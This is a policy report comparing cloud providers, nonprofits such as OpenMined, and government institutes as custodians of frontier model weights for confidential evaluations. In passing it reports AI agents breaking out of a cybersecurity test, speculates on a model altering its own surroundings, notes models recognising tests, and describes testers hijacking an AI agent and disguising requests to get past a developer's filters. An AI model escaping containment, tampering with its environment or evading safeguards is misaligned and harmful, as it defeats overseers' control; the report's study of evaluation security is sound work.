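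The evaluators never saw the weights. Google DeepMind saw neither the questions nor the model's replies, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI's staff encrypted the questions, then decrypted the replies and did the judging themselves.

The machine was a standard Google Cloud model, the a3-highgpu-1g, with one Nvidia H100 graphics processor, which has 80 gigabytes of memory, and an Intel processor that encrypts the rest of the machine's memory. Trask and colleagues do not report how many questions the evaluators asked, how long the test ran or how the model scored. Their figure for the slowdown, less than 5 per cent, comes from an Nvidia article, not the pilot. The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can carry out the procedure with real secrets at stake, but it provides no evidence about how safe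 Gemini is or how long a full benchmark would take.

### What the evaluators had to take on trust

The pilot fell short of its own design in several places, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge.

| What the design requires | What happened in the pilot |
|---|---|
| Anyone can rebuild the enclave's software from public source code and get the same fingerprint | The source code of Google's guest operating system, the one that runs inside the enclave, is open. Outsiders cannot reproduce the individual builds, because each build uses private signing keys |
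| Each party checks the hardware's report for itself, without a central service | Google's services signed and verified the report |
| Redacted code calls only functions on an approved list | Gemini depends on some proprietary code that Google could not replace in time, so part of the code escaped both inspection and the list |

Google told AVERI about the proprietary code, and AVERI accepted the arrangement.

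Any one of these gaps might be tolerable if the cloud provider were independent of the developer, because a developer that wanted to read the questions would then need the provider's help. Here both belonged to Google, which also ran the service that verified the enclave. AVERI and Singapore's institute had strong protection against an accidental leak, such as questions left in a log that is later used for training, but they relied largely on Google's good faith not to seek out the questions deliberately.

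Nothing suggests that Google abused its position, and doing so would have risked a scandal over one set of questions about a small model. OpenMined, the software supplier, was not wholly separate from Google either. Andrew Trask, the paper's first author, lists affiliations with both organizations, and half of the 30 authors list Google. The affiliations and the technical limits are in the paper, so readers can allow for them.

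An evaluator that cannot inspect the cloud's software could rely on someone else's inspection. The security consultancy NCC Group (2025) reviewed a different Google enclave system, Private AI Compute, using ten consultants and 100 person-days of work. The review did not cover the underlying confidential computing platform, which is the part an outside evaluator most needs checked. A review for a weights enclave would have to include that platform.

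### Larger models and slower lawyers

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran entirely on a machine with a single graphics processor. The largest models won't fit on one. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which would fill the memory of 25 H100s and leave no room for the calculations. Newer processors have more memory, but a model of that size still needs several working together.

When an enclave spans several machines, each machine needs its own attestation, and every connection between them has to be encrypted because the cloud provider owns the cables. Trask and colleagues name securing multiple machines as their next milestone, along with hiding the model's architecture from evaluators. A cloud provider is probably better placed to do this than any other outside host, since it already links thousands of processors for ordinary customers, but no cloud provider has yet done it in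 a published double-blind test.

Fast rental also helps less than it might, because legal agreements and code review remain the main bottleneck. A cloud provider can supply a machine in minutes, but the evaluator gains little if the lawyers need three months. Standard contracts would help more than quicker access to machines, and a provider with thousands of business customers has plenty of practice writing them.

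### On a rival's cloud

If Google had run the same test on Microsoft's cloud, the evaluators would have been safer, because Google would have needed Microsoft's help to read their questions, and Microsoft has no obvious reason to give it. But Google would have been more exposed, because its weights would have been in an AI competitor's data center and it would have had to trust Microsoft's attestation service as AVERI trusted Google's.

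Moving the enclave to a rival's cloud therefore shifts the risk from the evaluator to the developer. The pilot offers little evidence on whether developers would accept that shift, because Google's weights never left Google. Google's security and legal staff were satisfied that the enclave would keep the weights from the evaluators, but they never had to consider whether it would keep the weights from a hostile cloud provider.

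The closest precedent is Apple's decision to run some of its own models on Google Cloud, described in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Apple had previously used only its own data centres. It did not consider confidential computing sufficient by itself, partly because of side-channel attacks, in which someone who controls the surrounding machine infers secrets from indirect signs such as timing. Apple treats all the software on the machine, including the layers outside the enclave, as needing to be checked.

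Apple also keeps a permanent register of every piece of Google hardware in the system. Attestation for any component that could leak users' data must rest on at least two independent vendors, so no company can vouch for the machine alone. Apple controls the software, and it has promised to publish the finished programs and let outside researchers probe live machines.

These conditions would have closed much of the gap in the Gemini pilot, because an evaluator whose attestation relied on two independent vendors would not have had to trust Google's account of what was running.

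Apple's case is easier than a weights enclave in one respect, though. Apple's stated aim is to protect users' data, and it built its models with technology from Google's Gemini family, so Google has less to gain from stealing Apple's models than OpenAI's. Google is also willing to redesign its systems for Apple, and engineers from Intel and Nvidia took part in the work, according to Google Cloud (2026). A nonprofit evaluator renting one machine for a week could not ask for that, but it could benefit if Google offered the same protections to everyone.

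### Landlords with a stake in the tenant

Clouds and developers are partners as well as rivals. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reported that Amazon and Google have invested tens of billions of dollars in Anthropic, supply its computing power, sell its models and compete with it. In 2025, 47 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came through those two clouds. By Reuters' calculation, they kept about 16 cents of every dollar.

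OpenAI is in a similar position. Microsoft had a 27 per cent stake in October 2025 and still describes itself as a major shareholder. Amazon has since invested in OpenAI too, and The Next Web reported that the investment was Amazon's largest in any company. OpenAI promised to spend $100 billion on Amazon's computing over eight years.

| Cloud | Ties to OpenAI | Ties to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Shareholder, supplier, licensee of its models | Investor, supplier, reseller |
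| Amazon | Shareholder, supplier, reseller | Shareholder, supplier, reseller, competitor |
| Google | Supplier, competitor | Shareholder, supplier, reseller, competitor |

A cloud that owns shares in a developer, or earns a commission on its sales, loses money when an evaluation delays a release or frightens customers. A cloud that sells its own models would profit from seeing the developer's weights. Amazon and Google have both conflicts of interest with Anthropic, and the two don't cancel out, because the first threatens the evaluator and the second threatens the developer.

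Anthropic says in its prospectus that reliance on a few partners "creates complex dynamics that could give rise to conflicts of interest". According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company also warned investors that the clouds might favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to computing capacity. A prospectus has to list possible risks, so these warnings are not evidence that any cloud has favoured its own models.

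A cloud provider has a good commercial reason to behave well. Anthropic's long-term computing commitments exceeded $417 billion by early 2026, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts them at roughly $800 billion by October. A cloud that stole one tenant's weights would risk losing contracts on that scale, and other tenants would leave too. This incentive protects evaluators less, because they are tiny customers and a cloud that quietly favoured a developer would be pleasing a large one.

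### How far encryption answers the objection

Defenders of cloud hosting reply that the cloud provider's motives hardly matter if it can't see inside the enclave. If the memory is encrypted and both parties have checked the attestation, Amazon could own half the company under test and still learn nothing from the machine. This argument is strong for the contents of the enclave, provided that someone other than the cloud provider can verify the attestation and the building is secure against physical tampering. The Gemini pilot did not meet the first condition, but Apple's arrangement suggests that a cloud provider can.

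Encryption does not hide that an evaluation is taking place. The cloud provider knows who rented the machines, how many, and for how long. A competitor could infer from a sudden order for a large enclave that a developer has a new model almost ready. Even the published details of the Gemini pilot hint at the model's size. The model ran on one 80-gigabyte processor, so at one byte per weight it probably has no more than about 80 billion weights.

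Encryption also cannot keep the machine switched on. A cloud provider can raise its price, give the capacity to a better customer or decline the work. When processors are scarce, it could do any of these without intending to obstruct an evaluation, and the evaluator would find it hard to prove that obstruction was the intent.

A cloud company could reasonably refuse to host dangerous tests. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, a company with thousands of other tenants might not want the next such test in its data centre. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could help, because a model that altered its own surroundings would change the fingerprint and halt the machine. But the chip takes the fingerprints as the software loads. They also warn that an administrator who could log in later might change the code after the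 report had gone out. A model might do the same, so the enclave would need a way to measure its software again during the test.

The reply is weakest when the cloud also operates the enclave. The operator usually decides which results may leave, and for white-box work that means reading them and using judgement. Encryption cannot hide findings from the person who has to review them. An evaluator has much less to fear if the cloud only supplies machines and power, and someone without shares in the developer reviews the outputs.

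### Oracle and TikTok

Oracle, another American cloud company, has already acted as custodian of a sensitive algorithm under government pressure. American officials feared that China could use TikTok, then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, to collect data on Americans or influence what they saw. In 2022 TikTok began routing its American traffic through Oracle's cloud. ByteDance also proposed an agreement under which Oracle would inspect TikTok's source code and build the app from the inspected code.

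The government decided this was not enough. The Justice Department told a federal appeals court that the code had about two billion lines and that Oracle had estimated it would need three years to review them. TikTok's engineers would keep changing the code in the meantime. Officials also doubted they could tell whether ByteDance was following the agreement. In April 2024, Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

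Oracle kept the job when a new joint venture took over TikTok's American operations in January 2026, and it bought 15 per cent of the venture. ByteDance kept just under 20 per cent. Oracle stores the American data and the recommendation algorithm, and checks that the venture complies with its security terms.

A weights enclave would be easier to run in some ways than Oracle's arrangement. The custodian would have to keep the model in and let the agreed programs run, but would not have to understand the model. The model would also stay the same throughout the test, whereas Oracle had to vouch for a product that changed every day. But the government's main doubt was whether anyone could check that the arrangement worked, and that applies to enclaves too. Reproducible software and independent attestation would partly address this doubt, and both were among the things the Gemini pilot lacked.

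Oracle's independence was in question even before it bought its stake. In 2024 it warned investors that losing TikTok as a customer would hurt its revenue, so it had a financial interest in the survival of the company it was supposed to police. A contract for an AI enclave could forbid the custodian to buy shares in the developer, but Microsoft already has a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon has one in Anthropic.

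## The case for a neutral nonprofit intermediary

Amazon, Microsoft and Google each own shares in a leading AI developer, compete with one, or both. A nonprofit that sells no models and does not report to a government ministry could avoid these conflicts of interest, so developers and evaluators might both accept it as an intermediary. The best-known candidate is OpenMined, which supplied the software for the 2024 trial with Anthropic and the 2026 double-blind evaluation of Gemini.

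### Why both sides might accept it

A nonprofit intermediary should reassure developers because it has no product that stolen weights would improve. Since it also has no sales to lose if a model does badly, it should reassure evaluators too.

An intermediary could also reduce the number of contracts needed. If six developers each want to work with the same thirty evaluators, and every pair negotiates its own contract, they need 180 contracts. If each organisation signs once with an intermediary on standard terms, they need 36. Both sides would still have to approve the code for each test, but legal agreements cause much of the delay in these evaluations, so having fewer to negotiate should shorten it.

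Academics probably have the most to gain from an intermediary. A developer is unlikely to embed a doctoral student who has a good idea about reading activations, and the student may not be able to move to San Francisco for four months. *OpenMined*, an entry in the British government's collection of AI assurance techniques, lists as a drawback of on-site audits that they limit who can do the work, and from where and when. An intermediary could publish its criteria for access and let anyone apply.

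Beers and Toner point to a model from social media, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill in the US Congress that would require companies to share internal information with researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted. The foundation would have no stake in the findings. But the bill would compel companies to cooperate, which a nonprofit cannot do. In OpenMined's early projects, the company could turn down any research question, so Beers and Toner want legislation as a backstop.

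### Running the software or holding the weights

A nonprofit could supply the enclave's software and manage approvals while someone else owns the machines, or it could own the machines and keep the weights on them. People who call for a "neutral intermediary" don't always say which they mean, and the two jobs need very different organisations.

A nonprofit that only runs the software doesn't need a readable copy of the weights. The main danger is a flaw or hidden function in its code, and publishing the code lets both sides look for one. A nonprofit that holds the weights is responsible for protecting them, so it needs guards, vetted staff and defences against professional thieves.

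OpenMined's known projects with companies are all of the software kind.

| Project | What the company supplied | Where the software ran |
|---|---|---|
| Dailymotion and LinkedIn, 2023 | Records of what their algorithms recommended | The companies' own cloud infrastructure |
| Anthropic and AISI, 2024 | GPT-2, standing in for a closed model | Microsoft's cloud |
| Google DeepMind, AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Google's cloud |

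The 2023 project grew out of the Christchurch Call, an international effort against extremist content that began after a terrorist attack in New Zealand. Four outside researchers queried data from Dailymotion and LinkedIn without seeing the underlying records. The software added random noise to the results to hide individual users, and each company set the limit on how much the results could reveal. One study found that Dailymotion's algorithm did not give sexually suggestive videos an unusual boost. Beers and Toner report that this approach avoided extensive legal review. However, the project protected user data and business records rather than a model, and a company can survive a leak of such data more easily than the loss of its best weights.

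OpenMined does not seem to want to store the weights of several developers. *Building the public network for non-public information* describes OpenMined's goal as a network in which "data stays where it lives", and argues against handing data to central providers. A nonprofit that stored those weights would be a central provider.

A nonprofit could also rebuild the enclave's software from the public source code before every evaluation and publish whether its build's fingerprint matches that of the software in the enclave. Trask and colleagues point out that a single honest rebuilder who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. The nonprofit would need skilled engineers and a reputation for honesty, but very little capital and no building of its own. It could not have run this check for the Gemini pilot, because Google's builds were not reproducible.

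### The 2024 pilot

The most detailed public record of a nonprofit acting as intermediary comes from the trial with Anthropic and AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, presents the trial mainly as a test of whether two organisations could agree on a computation when each had something to keep secret. The trial used public stand-ins for both Anthropic's models and AISI's confidential tests. The stand-in for the tests was five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions and answers.

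Anthropic and AISI each set up their own servers to store the real material and a mock version with the same format but invented contents. OpenMined's software also ran on a third machine, an enclave in Microsoft's Azure cloud with an Nvidia H100 graphics processor and an AMD processor that encrypted the memory.

A researcher wrote the evaluation code using only the mock versions, and attached rules on what could go in, what could come out and how the code could run. Staff at Anthropic and AISI reviewed the code separately and signed all of it, and they could check every action in a shared log. The enclave then ran the code and sent the results to the researcher.

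The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, from agreeing on the computation to receiving the results. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Beers and Toner report that the run took under two hours, which is consistent with this.

Even 28 minutes is a best case, because everyone who had to approve was on the same call, there were five questions, and nobody had a real secret to protect. The organisers also meant to judge the bureaucratic burden by how long each organisation took to get permission to take part, but they don't report those times. Those figures would have been more useful, because if permission took three months, a half-hour meeting would add little to the delay.

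The pilot also deliberately let the researcher see GPT-2's whole architecture, which did no harm because it was already public. Anthropic would presumably not accept that for a current Claude model, so the method has to protect the architecture too before outsiders can use it for white-box work on closed models.

The other lessons were about people. Participants had to deal with a lot of low-level security detail, and some asked for something like the padlock in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates. Between 2021 and 2023, a designer who had led work on an earlier OpenMined platform held interviews and workshops with AI laboratories, campaign groups, policy advisers and academics. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, which drew on that research, similarly found that collaborations struggled even when the protections worked, because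 people were unsure what the guarantees meant or how the agreed rules would be enforced. The designer's prototypes included a simplified view for staff who don't read code and a page where each party could vote on a proposed computation.

The pilot's timings also suggest that design is the problem, so this finding doesn't rest only on the views of designers, who may be inclined to reach it. If design is the problem, an intermediary can contribute most by helping two wary institutions agree, which doesn't require a data centre.

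### A shared facility for open models

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) comes closer to the other kind of intermediary, because it runs models for outsiders and lets them work on the internals. Northeastern University develops it with a $9 million grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Even here, the team that runs the service does not own the machines, because the University of Illinois supplies the computing through its National Center for Supercomputing Applications.

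NDIF lists one machine with eight Nvidia H200 processors and six machines with four smaller A40s each. The models it hosts include several versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, the largest with 405 billion weights, and DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion. Researchers and students can open an account and use them for free. NDIF counts more than 110 published papers that used the service or its software library, NNsight, and it runs training with a network of 63 universities and colleges.

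In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) explain the method they developed. A researcher writes ordinary code that reads or changes the model's internal computations. NNsight first turns the code into a graph, a structured list of what to read or change and at which point. The server then inserts those steps into the model's own computation, runs it and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. In one example, a few lines of code activate three of the model's neurons, which changes the model's ending to a sentence from "truth" to "lie". Many people can run experiments on the same loaded copy of a model, so no one has to pay for a private one.

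This would suit a closed model well, since the researcher never needs a copy of the weights. A custodian could inspect each graph before running it and refuse to return certain values. The 2024 pilot's organisers suggested adding NNsight to their system to help hide a model's architecture. But NDIF works with models that anyone can download, so it has had little reason to restrict what users can retrieve. NNsight's users can compute gradients and update weights. For a closed model, someone would have to decide which of these operations are safe.

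NDIF does not offer closed models because their developers keep the weights secret. When the project began, Northeastern University (2024) said researchers would instead work with open models from companies such as Mistral and Meta. Hardware would soon become an obstacle too, because a model with a trillion weights would not fit on NDIF's largest machine. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues estimate that running a model with 530 billion weights takes a terabyte of memory, and that machine has only slightly more.

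NDIF is good evidence that academics will use a shared facility if someone builds one, but weaker evidence that they need closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers on the internals of language models and found that 60.6 per cent of those published since February 2023 used models scoring below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, even though much stronger open models were available by then. Many researchers evidently lacked the machines or the engineering help to use the stronger models. A facility for open models can provide both without any developer's permission. The need for closed weights is clearer in safety testing, which examines how a particular company's model behaves.

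### How neutral a nonprofit really is

OpenMined sells nothing, so it depends on contributions. According to its 2024 tax return, reproduced by the data site Siviq, its revenue was $6.1 million, all from contributions except about $7,000 in investment income.

Open Philanthropy stands out among the donors. It recommended a $6 million grant for OpenMined's AI auditing software, and later another of $10.9 million over two years. Good Ventures, a foundation that awards many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, describes the second grant as support for using secure enclaves in evaluations of leading models. Most of the money that Open Philanthropy directs comes from two people, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, as it explains in *Governance*.

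The same philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also donates to AVERI, according to AllMind's summary of a Fortune article. It has therefore supported both the software supplier and one of the two evaluators in the Gemini pilot. There is no sign that it tried to influence the result, and a funder interested in AI safety has good reason to want honest tests. The greater risk is probably that it changes its priorities and the intermediary and some of its users lose their funding in the same year.

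OpenMined has taken company money too. Its old page on Open Collective, a platform where groups publish their finances, shows $500,000 from Microsoft, about $499,000 from Twitter and $600,000 from Meta. Together these are about two-fifths of the $3.9 million that passed through that account. Microsoft and Meta develop AI models, and either might one day want OpenMined to handle an evaluation of its models.

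Staff ties are harder to avoid than financial ties. Andrew Trask, OpenMined's founder and executive director, is also a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, according to his profile at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Open source code limits what a biased supplier could hide. But if OpenMined had to judge a dispute between Google and an evaluator, Trask would have to recuse himself.

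People also move between nonprofits and AI developers. Miles Brundage, who co-founded AVERI, used to lead policy research at OpenAI (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). Stefan Heimersheim worked at Apollo Research and then at the nonprofit FAR.AI until February 2026, and is now at Google DeepMind, according to his FAR.AI profile. Neither move is improper, and people who have worked at a developer know where to look. Still, an employee who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason not to annoy it, and a nonprofit will struggle to match what developers pay.

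For a nonprofit that holds weights, the lack of capital is a worse problem than any of this. OpenMined ended 2024 with $3.7 million in assets and owned no buildings. That year it spent $2,471 on insurance and $2,328 on premises. The return also lists 22 people working for it outside the United States, across seven regions. These arrangements are sensible for a software project, but they are nothing like those of a secure site. If thieves took a leading developer's weights from such an organisation, the developer could sue it into bankruptcy and still recover almost none of the loss.

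Large companies have security teams that have dealt with foreign intelligence services for years. A nonprofit would have to build such a team from scratch, and attackers are already interested in this field, as METR found in 2026. Neutrality would not protect the nonprofit from them, and holding copies of several developers' weights would make it a more tempting target than any of those developers' evaluators.

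### Charters, boards and rented rooms

Defenders of the nonprofit model can answer some of these objections with funding rules. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together, accepts corporate funding only as general support. In *Transparency and Governance*, it says this keeps companies from gaining undue influence over its agenda or particular programmes. AVERI takes no cash from developers of leading models, though it does accept credits for using their models, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). An intermediary could adopt either rule. The stricter one seems right for a body that may have to rule against a developer, because a developer that gives only general support can still decline to renew it.

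A nonprofit's board can divide control among different groups. An older version of the Partnership on AI's website describes bylaws that require equal numbers of directors from companies and from nonprofit organisations. OpenMined has three voting directors, two of them independent, and its officers and directors must disclose possible conflicts of interest every year. Three directors are too few for an intermediary that would hold several companies' most valuable property. A larger board could give developers and evaluators a few seats each and leave the majority to people who work for neither.

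More funders would also help. FAR.AI raised over $30 million from several sources, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* links that diversity to the organization's independence. But FAR.AI does research, and donors may be less eager to pay for an intermediary's guards and contract lawyers. The intermediary could also charge users, but fees would shut out many of the academics it is supposed to admit.

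Insurance is the obvious way to make up for a nonprofit's lack of capital, but no nonprofit is publicly known to be insured against the theft of a leading model's weights. An insurer would have to estimate the value of the weights and the chance of their theft without any past claims to go by.

Renting secure space has a better record. OpenMined's software ran on rented cloud machines in both the 2024 and the 2026 evaluations, and NDIF relies on a university's supercomputing centre. No nonprofit has yet announced renting a guarded room for closed weights. Renting also brings back the landlord's conflicts of interest, although a nonprofit could reduce them by using several landlords and placing each model with one that has no stake in its developer. It could test Gemini on Amazon's or Microsoft's machines, if Google agreed. Claude would have to run at a smaller cloud company, a university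 or a government site, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic.

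## The case for a government safety institute

A government site would avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a developer's investors host its model. Several governments have set up safety institutes, and the best known are Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both have tested leading models before release, but neither has announced ever holding a closed model's weights.

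### What a public body can offer

Like a nonprofit intermediary, a safety institute sells no models, but it doesn't depend on donors. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) put AISI's public funding at £100 million, around ten times the budget of its American counterpart.

A publicly funded institute has a public mandate. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, told TIME that a body that represents the public should make pivotal decisions about AI, and that only governments can legitimately claim to do so. Voters have at least some control over an institute because they can remove the ministers who oversee it, whereas developers choose their embedded evaluators and donors choose which nonprofits to support.

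Governments also know things that they will not tell a company. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that working out how a model could contribute to a disaster often takes highly sensitive information about particular methods and the people who might use them. In its early tests, AISI did not enter classified material into the models because they ran on the companies' servers, so its testers used substitutes. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that a model able to give detailed advice on a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one.

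That is a reasonable way to measure general laboratory skill, but it works less well for finding out whether a model knows a specific secret, such as a detail of a weapon's design, because testers have to ask about the secret itself. If the weights were in an enclave on secure government machines, testers could ask without the developer seeing the question. An ordinary commercial cloud or a nonprofit could not easily offer that privacy.

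The institutes have attracted capable staff. AISI hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the companies' accounts of its work are favourable. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI could take over the session about half the time by combining the flaws with an attack on the AI itself. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

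Government testers also found a way to disguise harmful requests that got past Anthropic's filters. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), this discovery led the company to restructure its safeguards. Both companies had an interest in presenting the partnership as a success, but neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate the flaws in its own products. These results show that the institutes are competent and that they can do a lot without the weights.

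### The access they have had

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, persuaded OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to promise "early or priority access" to their models, but nobody had settled what that meant. British officials asked for the weights, and TIME reported that the companies would not consider it. They had spent millions of dollars securing the weights, and if they gave the weights to one government, others would ask too. The officials decided they could run their tests through a chat interface, dropped the request, and privately conceded that making it had been a mistake.

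AISI still worried that the companies would watch its tests. Under a compromise, its staff worked on the companies' servers, the companies kept no logs of the tests, and testers did not have to identify themselves. AISI had no technical way to check that logging was off, so the arrangement relied on a promise of mutual secrecy and was not an enclave.

By 2025 both institutes had much deeper access. Anthropic gave them versions of its models ranging from fully protected to completely unprotected, along with documents on how its safeguards worked. It also let them see the scores that its harmful-content classifiers gave each exchange. OpenAI gave AISI "helpful-only" models, which have certain guardrails removed, and let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also switched off some protections during the tests, including the system that bans suspicious accounts. Disabling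 account bans suggests that AISI was working through accounts on OpenAI's service, although neither party says whose machines it used.

Classifier scores and a monitor's reasoning are internal signals of a kind, but they come from the safeguards around the model and are not activations. Most of this access therefore fits the first of Charnock and colleagues' three proposed levels, which already includes model versions without safety training.

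NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, is the most recent official account of CAISI's testing. It announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST says developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, and that the agreements support testing in classified environments. A classified test might well require the model to run on government machines, but NIST does not say whether any model has done so, or whether any developer has handed over weights.

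The public record on Singapore's AI Safety Institute is thinner. It had only prompts in the double-blind evaluation of Gemini, but we can't infer from that what access it has had to other closed models.

| Institute | Prompts | Versions without safeguards | Internal signals | Weights | Whose machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Yes | Yes, from OpenAI and Anthropic | Data from safeguards; no public record of activations | Requested in 2023, then dropped; no public record of access since | The companies' in early tests; unclear for 2025 and 2026 |
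| CAISI | Yes | Yes, from several developers | Classifier scores from Anthropic; no public record of activations | No public record | Unclear |
| Singapore's institute | Yes | No public record | No public record | Hidden in the Gemini test; no public record otherwise | Google's in the Gemini test; unclear otherwise |

AISI's list of what evaluators need is modest: a helpful-only version of the model, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and an interface for retraining the model. But Irving told TIME that AISI would ask for weights again, "more intensely", if it needed them. Officials dropped the request in 2023 because a chat interface was enough for the tests they had in mind. That reason is weaker now that models can recognise a test without mentioning it.

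### Machines that could hold the weights

Britain has a public computer large enough for the job. Isambard-AI, which the University of Bristol runs with government funding, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 processors, each with 96 gigabytes of fast memory. A model with a trillion weights would fit on about 25 of them, less than half of one per cent of the machine, with some room left for the calculations.

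Isambard-AI is large enough to hold an enclave, but it is a shared research computer, so the enclave would need its own section, separated from other users both physically and in software. The university would host the enclave and AISI would operate it, so a developer would have to trust the security of the university's building as well as the government's staff. There is no public record of anyone placing a closed model's weights on Isambard-AI.

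AISI would need new skills too. In January 2025 TIME reported that it lacked the infrastructure, expertise and access to examine the weights of leading models. Its published security measures include hiring testers to attack its systems regularly, keeping lists of who may see what, and giving each company and each pre-release test a code name. These are sensible precautions for confidential documents and for access through an interface, but they don't show that AISI could protect model weights from a determined foreign intelligence service.

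CAISI has started from the software side. In March 2026 it signed a research agreement with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as finding ways to evaluate AI when the model, the data or the test questions have to stay confidential. The two will use OpenMined's PySyft software, and the findings will inform voluntary standards. (A CRADA, or cooperative research and development agreement, lets a federal laboratory share staff and equipment with an outside partner but not pay it.)

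The agreement is a sign that an institute and a nonprofit could divide the work, with the government supplying the secret tests and the nonprofit supplying the software. So far it covers only research. NIST does not name a developer, model or machine, and the only use it gives as an example is measuring how AI affects workers' productivity, which is very different from testing whether a model has knowledge of weapons.

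### What the European Commission can demand

The British and American institutes depend on developers' consent, whereas the European Commission has legal powers. Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model to judge whether the developer is complying, if the information it has already requested is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access through an interface or other appropriate technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce such requests with fines of up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

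Article 92 does not mention weights. Someone reading it broadly could argue that "technical means" covers whatever an evaluation requires, and that legislators who included source code would hardly have meant to exclude weights. A developer would reply that the article grants access to a model, not possession of a copy. The developer's argument is stronger where an evaluator could do the same work on the developer's own machines. The Commission could probably insist on reading activations if it showed that an investigation needed them. A demand to store the weights in Brussels would be harder to justify, and a court would probably have to decide the matter.

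Developers can sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to give evaluators adequate access, and the code suggests several ways to provide it to outsiders after release, including an interface, a visit to the developer's premises and hardware that the developer supplies. All three leave the developer in control of the machines. Neither the Act nor the code clearly entitles the Commission to hold weights, though both would support an enclave that somebody else hosts.

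The Commission's power still helps outside evaluators, because a developer that knows it may have to open its model anyway has a reason to agree to an enclave on terms it helped write.

### Access that Washington can interrupt

Outside the EU, access is voluntary, so developers can withhold it. At the start of September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told members of Parliament that no organisation outside the United States had been given the model. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

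Later that month the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The administration changed its mind within about three weeks, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

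The reversal is good news for AISI, but no published rule supports it. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

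All of this concerned access to models that stayed with their developers. Sending the weights to Bristol would give an American official much more to object to, because a copy abroad is harder to withdraw than a login. An AISI enclave for American models would therefore need consent from the US government as well as the developer, and the government could withdraw it halfway through a project.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) argues that AISI should prove its value beyond its relationships with the leading developers, partly because its access to unreleased models has been under threat. A parliamentary committee prefers legislation, and counts the lack of a legal power to access models among ten critical weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI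 Safety and Security Bill*. A British law would help with Google DeepMind, which is based in London, although its parent company is American. Parliament could also require OpenAI and Anthropic to give access as a condition of doing business in Britain, but it could not make the US government let their weights leave the country.

For now, the government relies on persuasion. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (December 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham asks AI companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

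CAISI is in an easier position because the leading American developers are under its own government's jurisdiction. All five have agreements with it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. These agreements are also voluntary, but a developer that refused to work with CAISI would have to consider how the rest of the government might respond.

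### New names and new masters

A custodian that answers to ministers changes when new ministers take office. The British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name in February 2025. The Trump administration renamed the American institute that June, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". The administration later renegotiated the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit its own AI plan.

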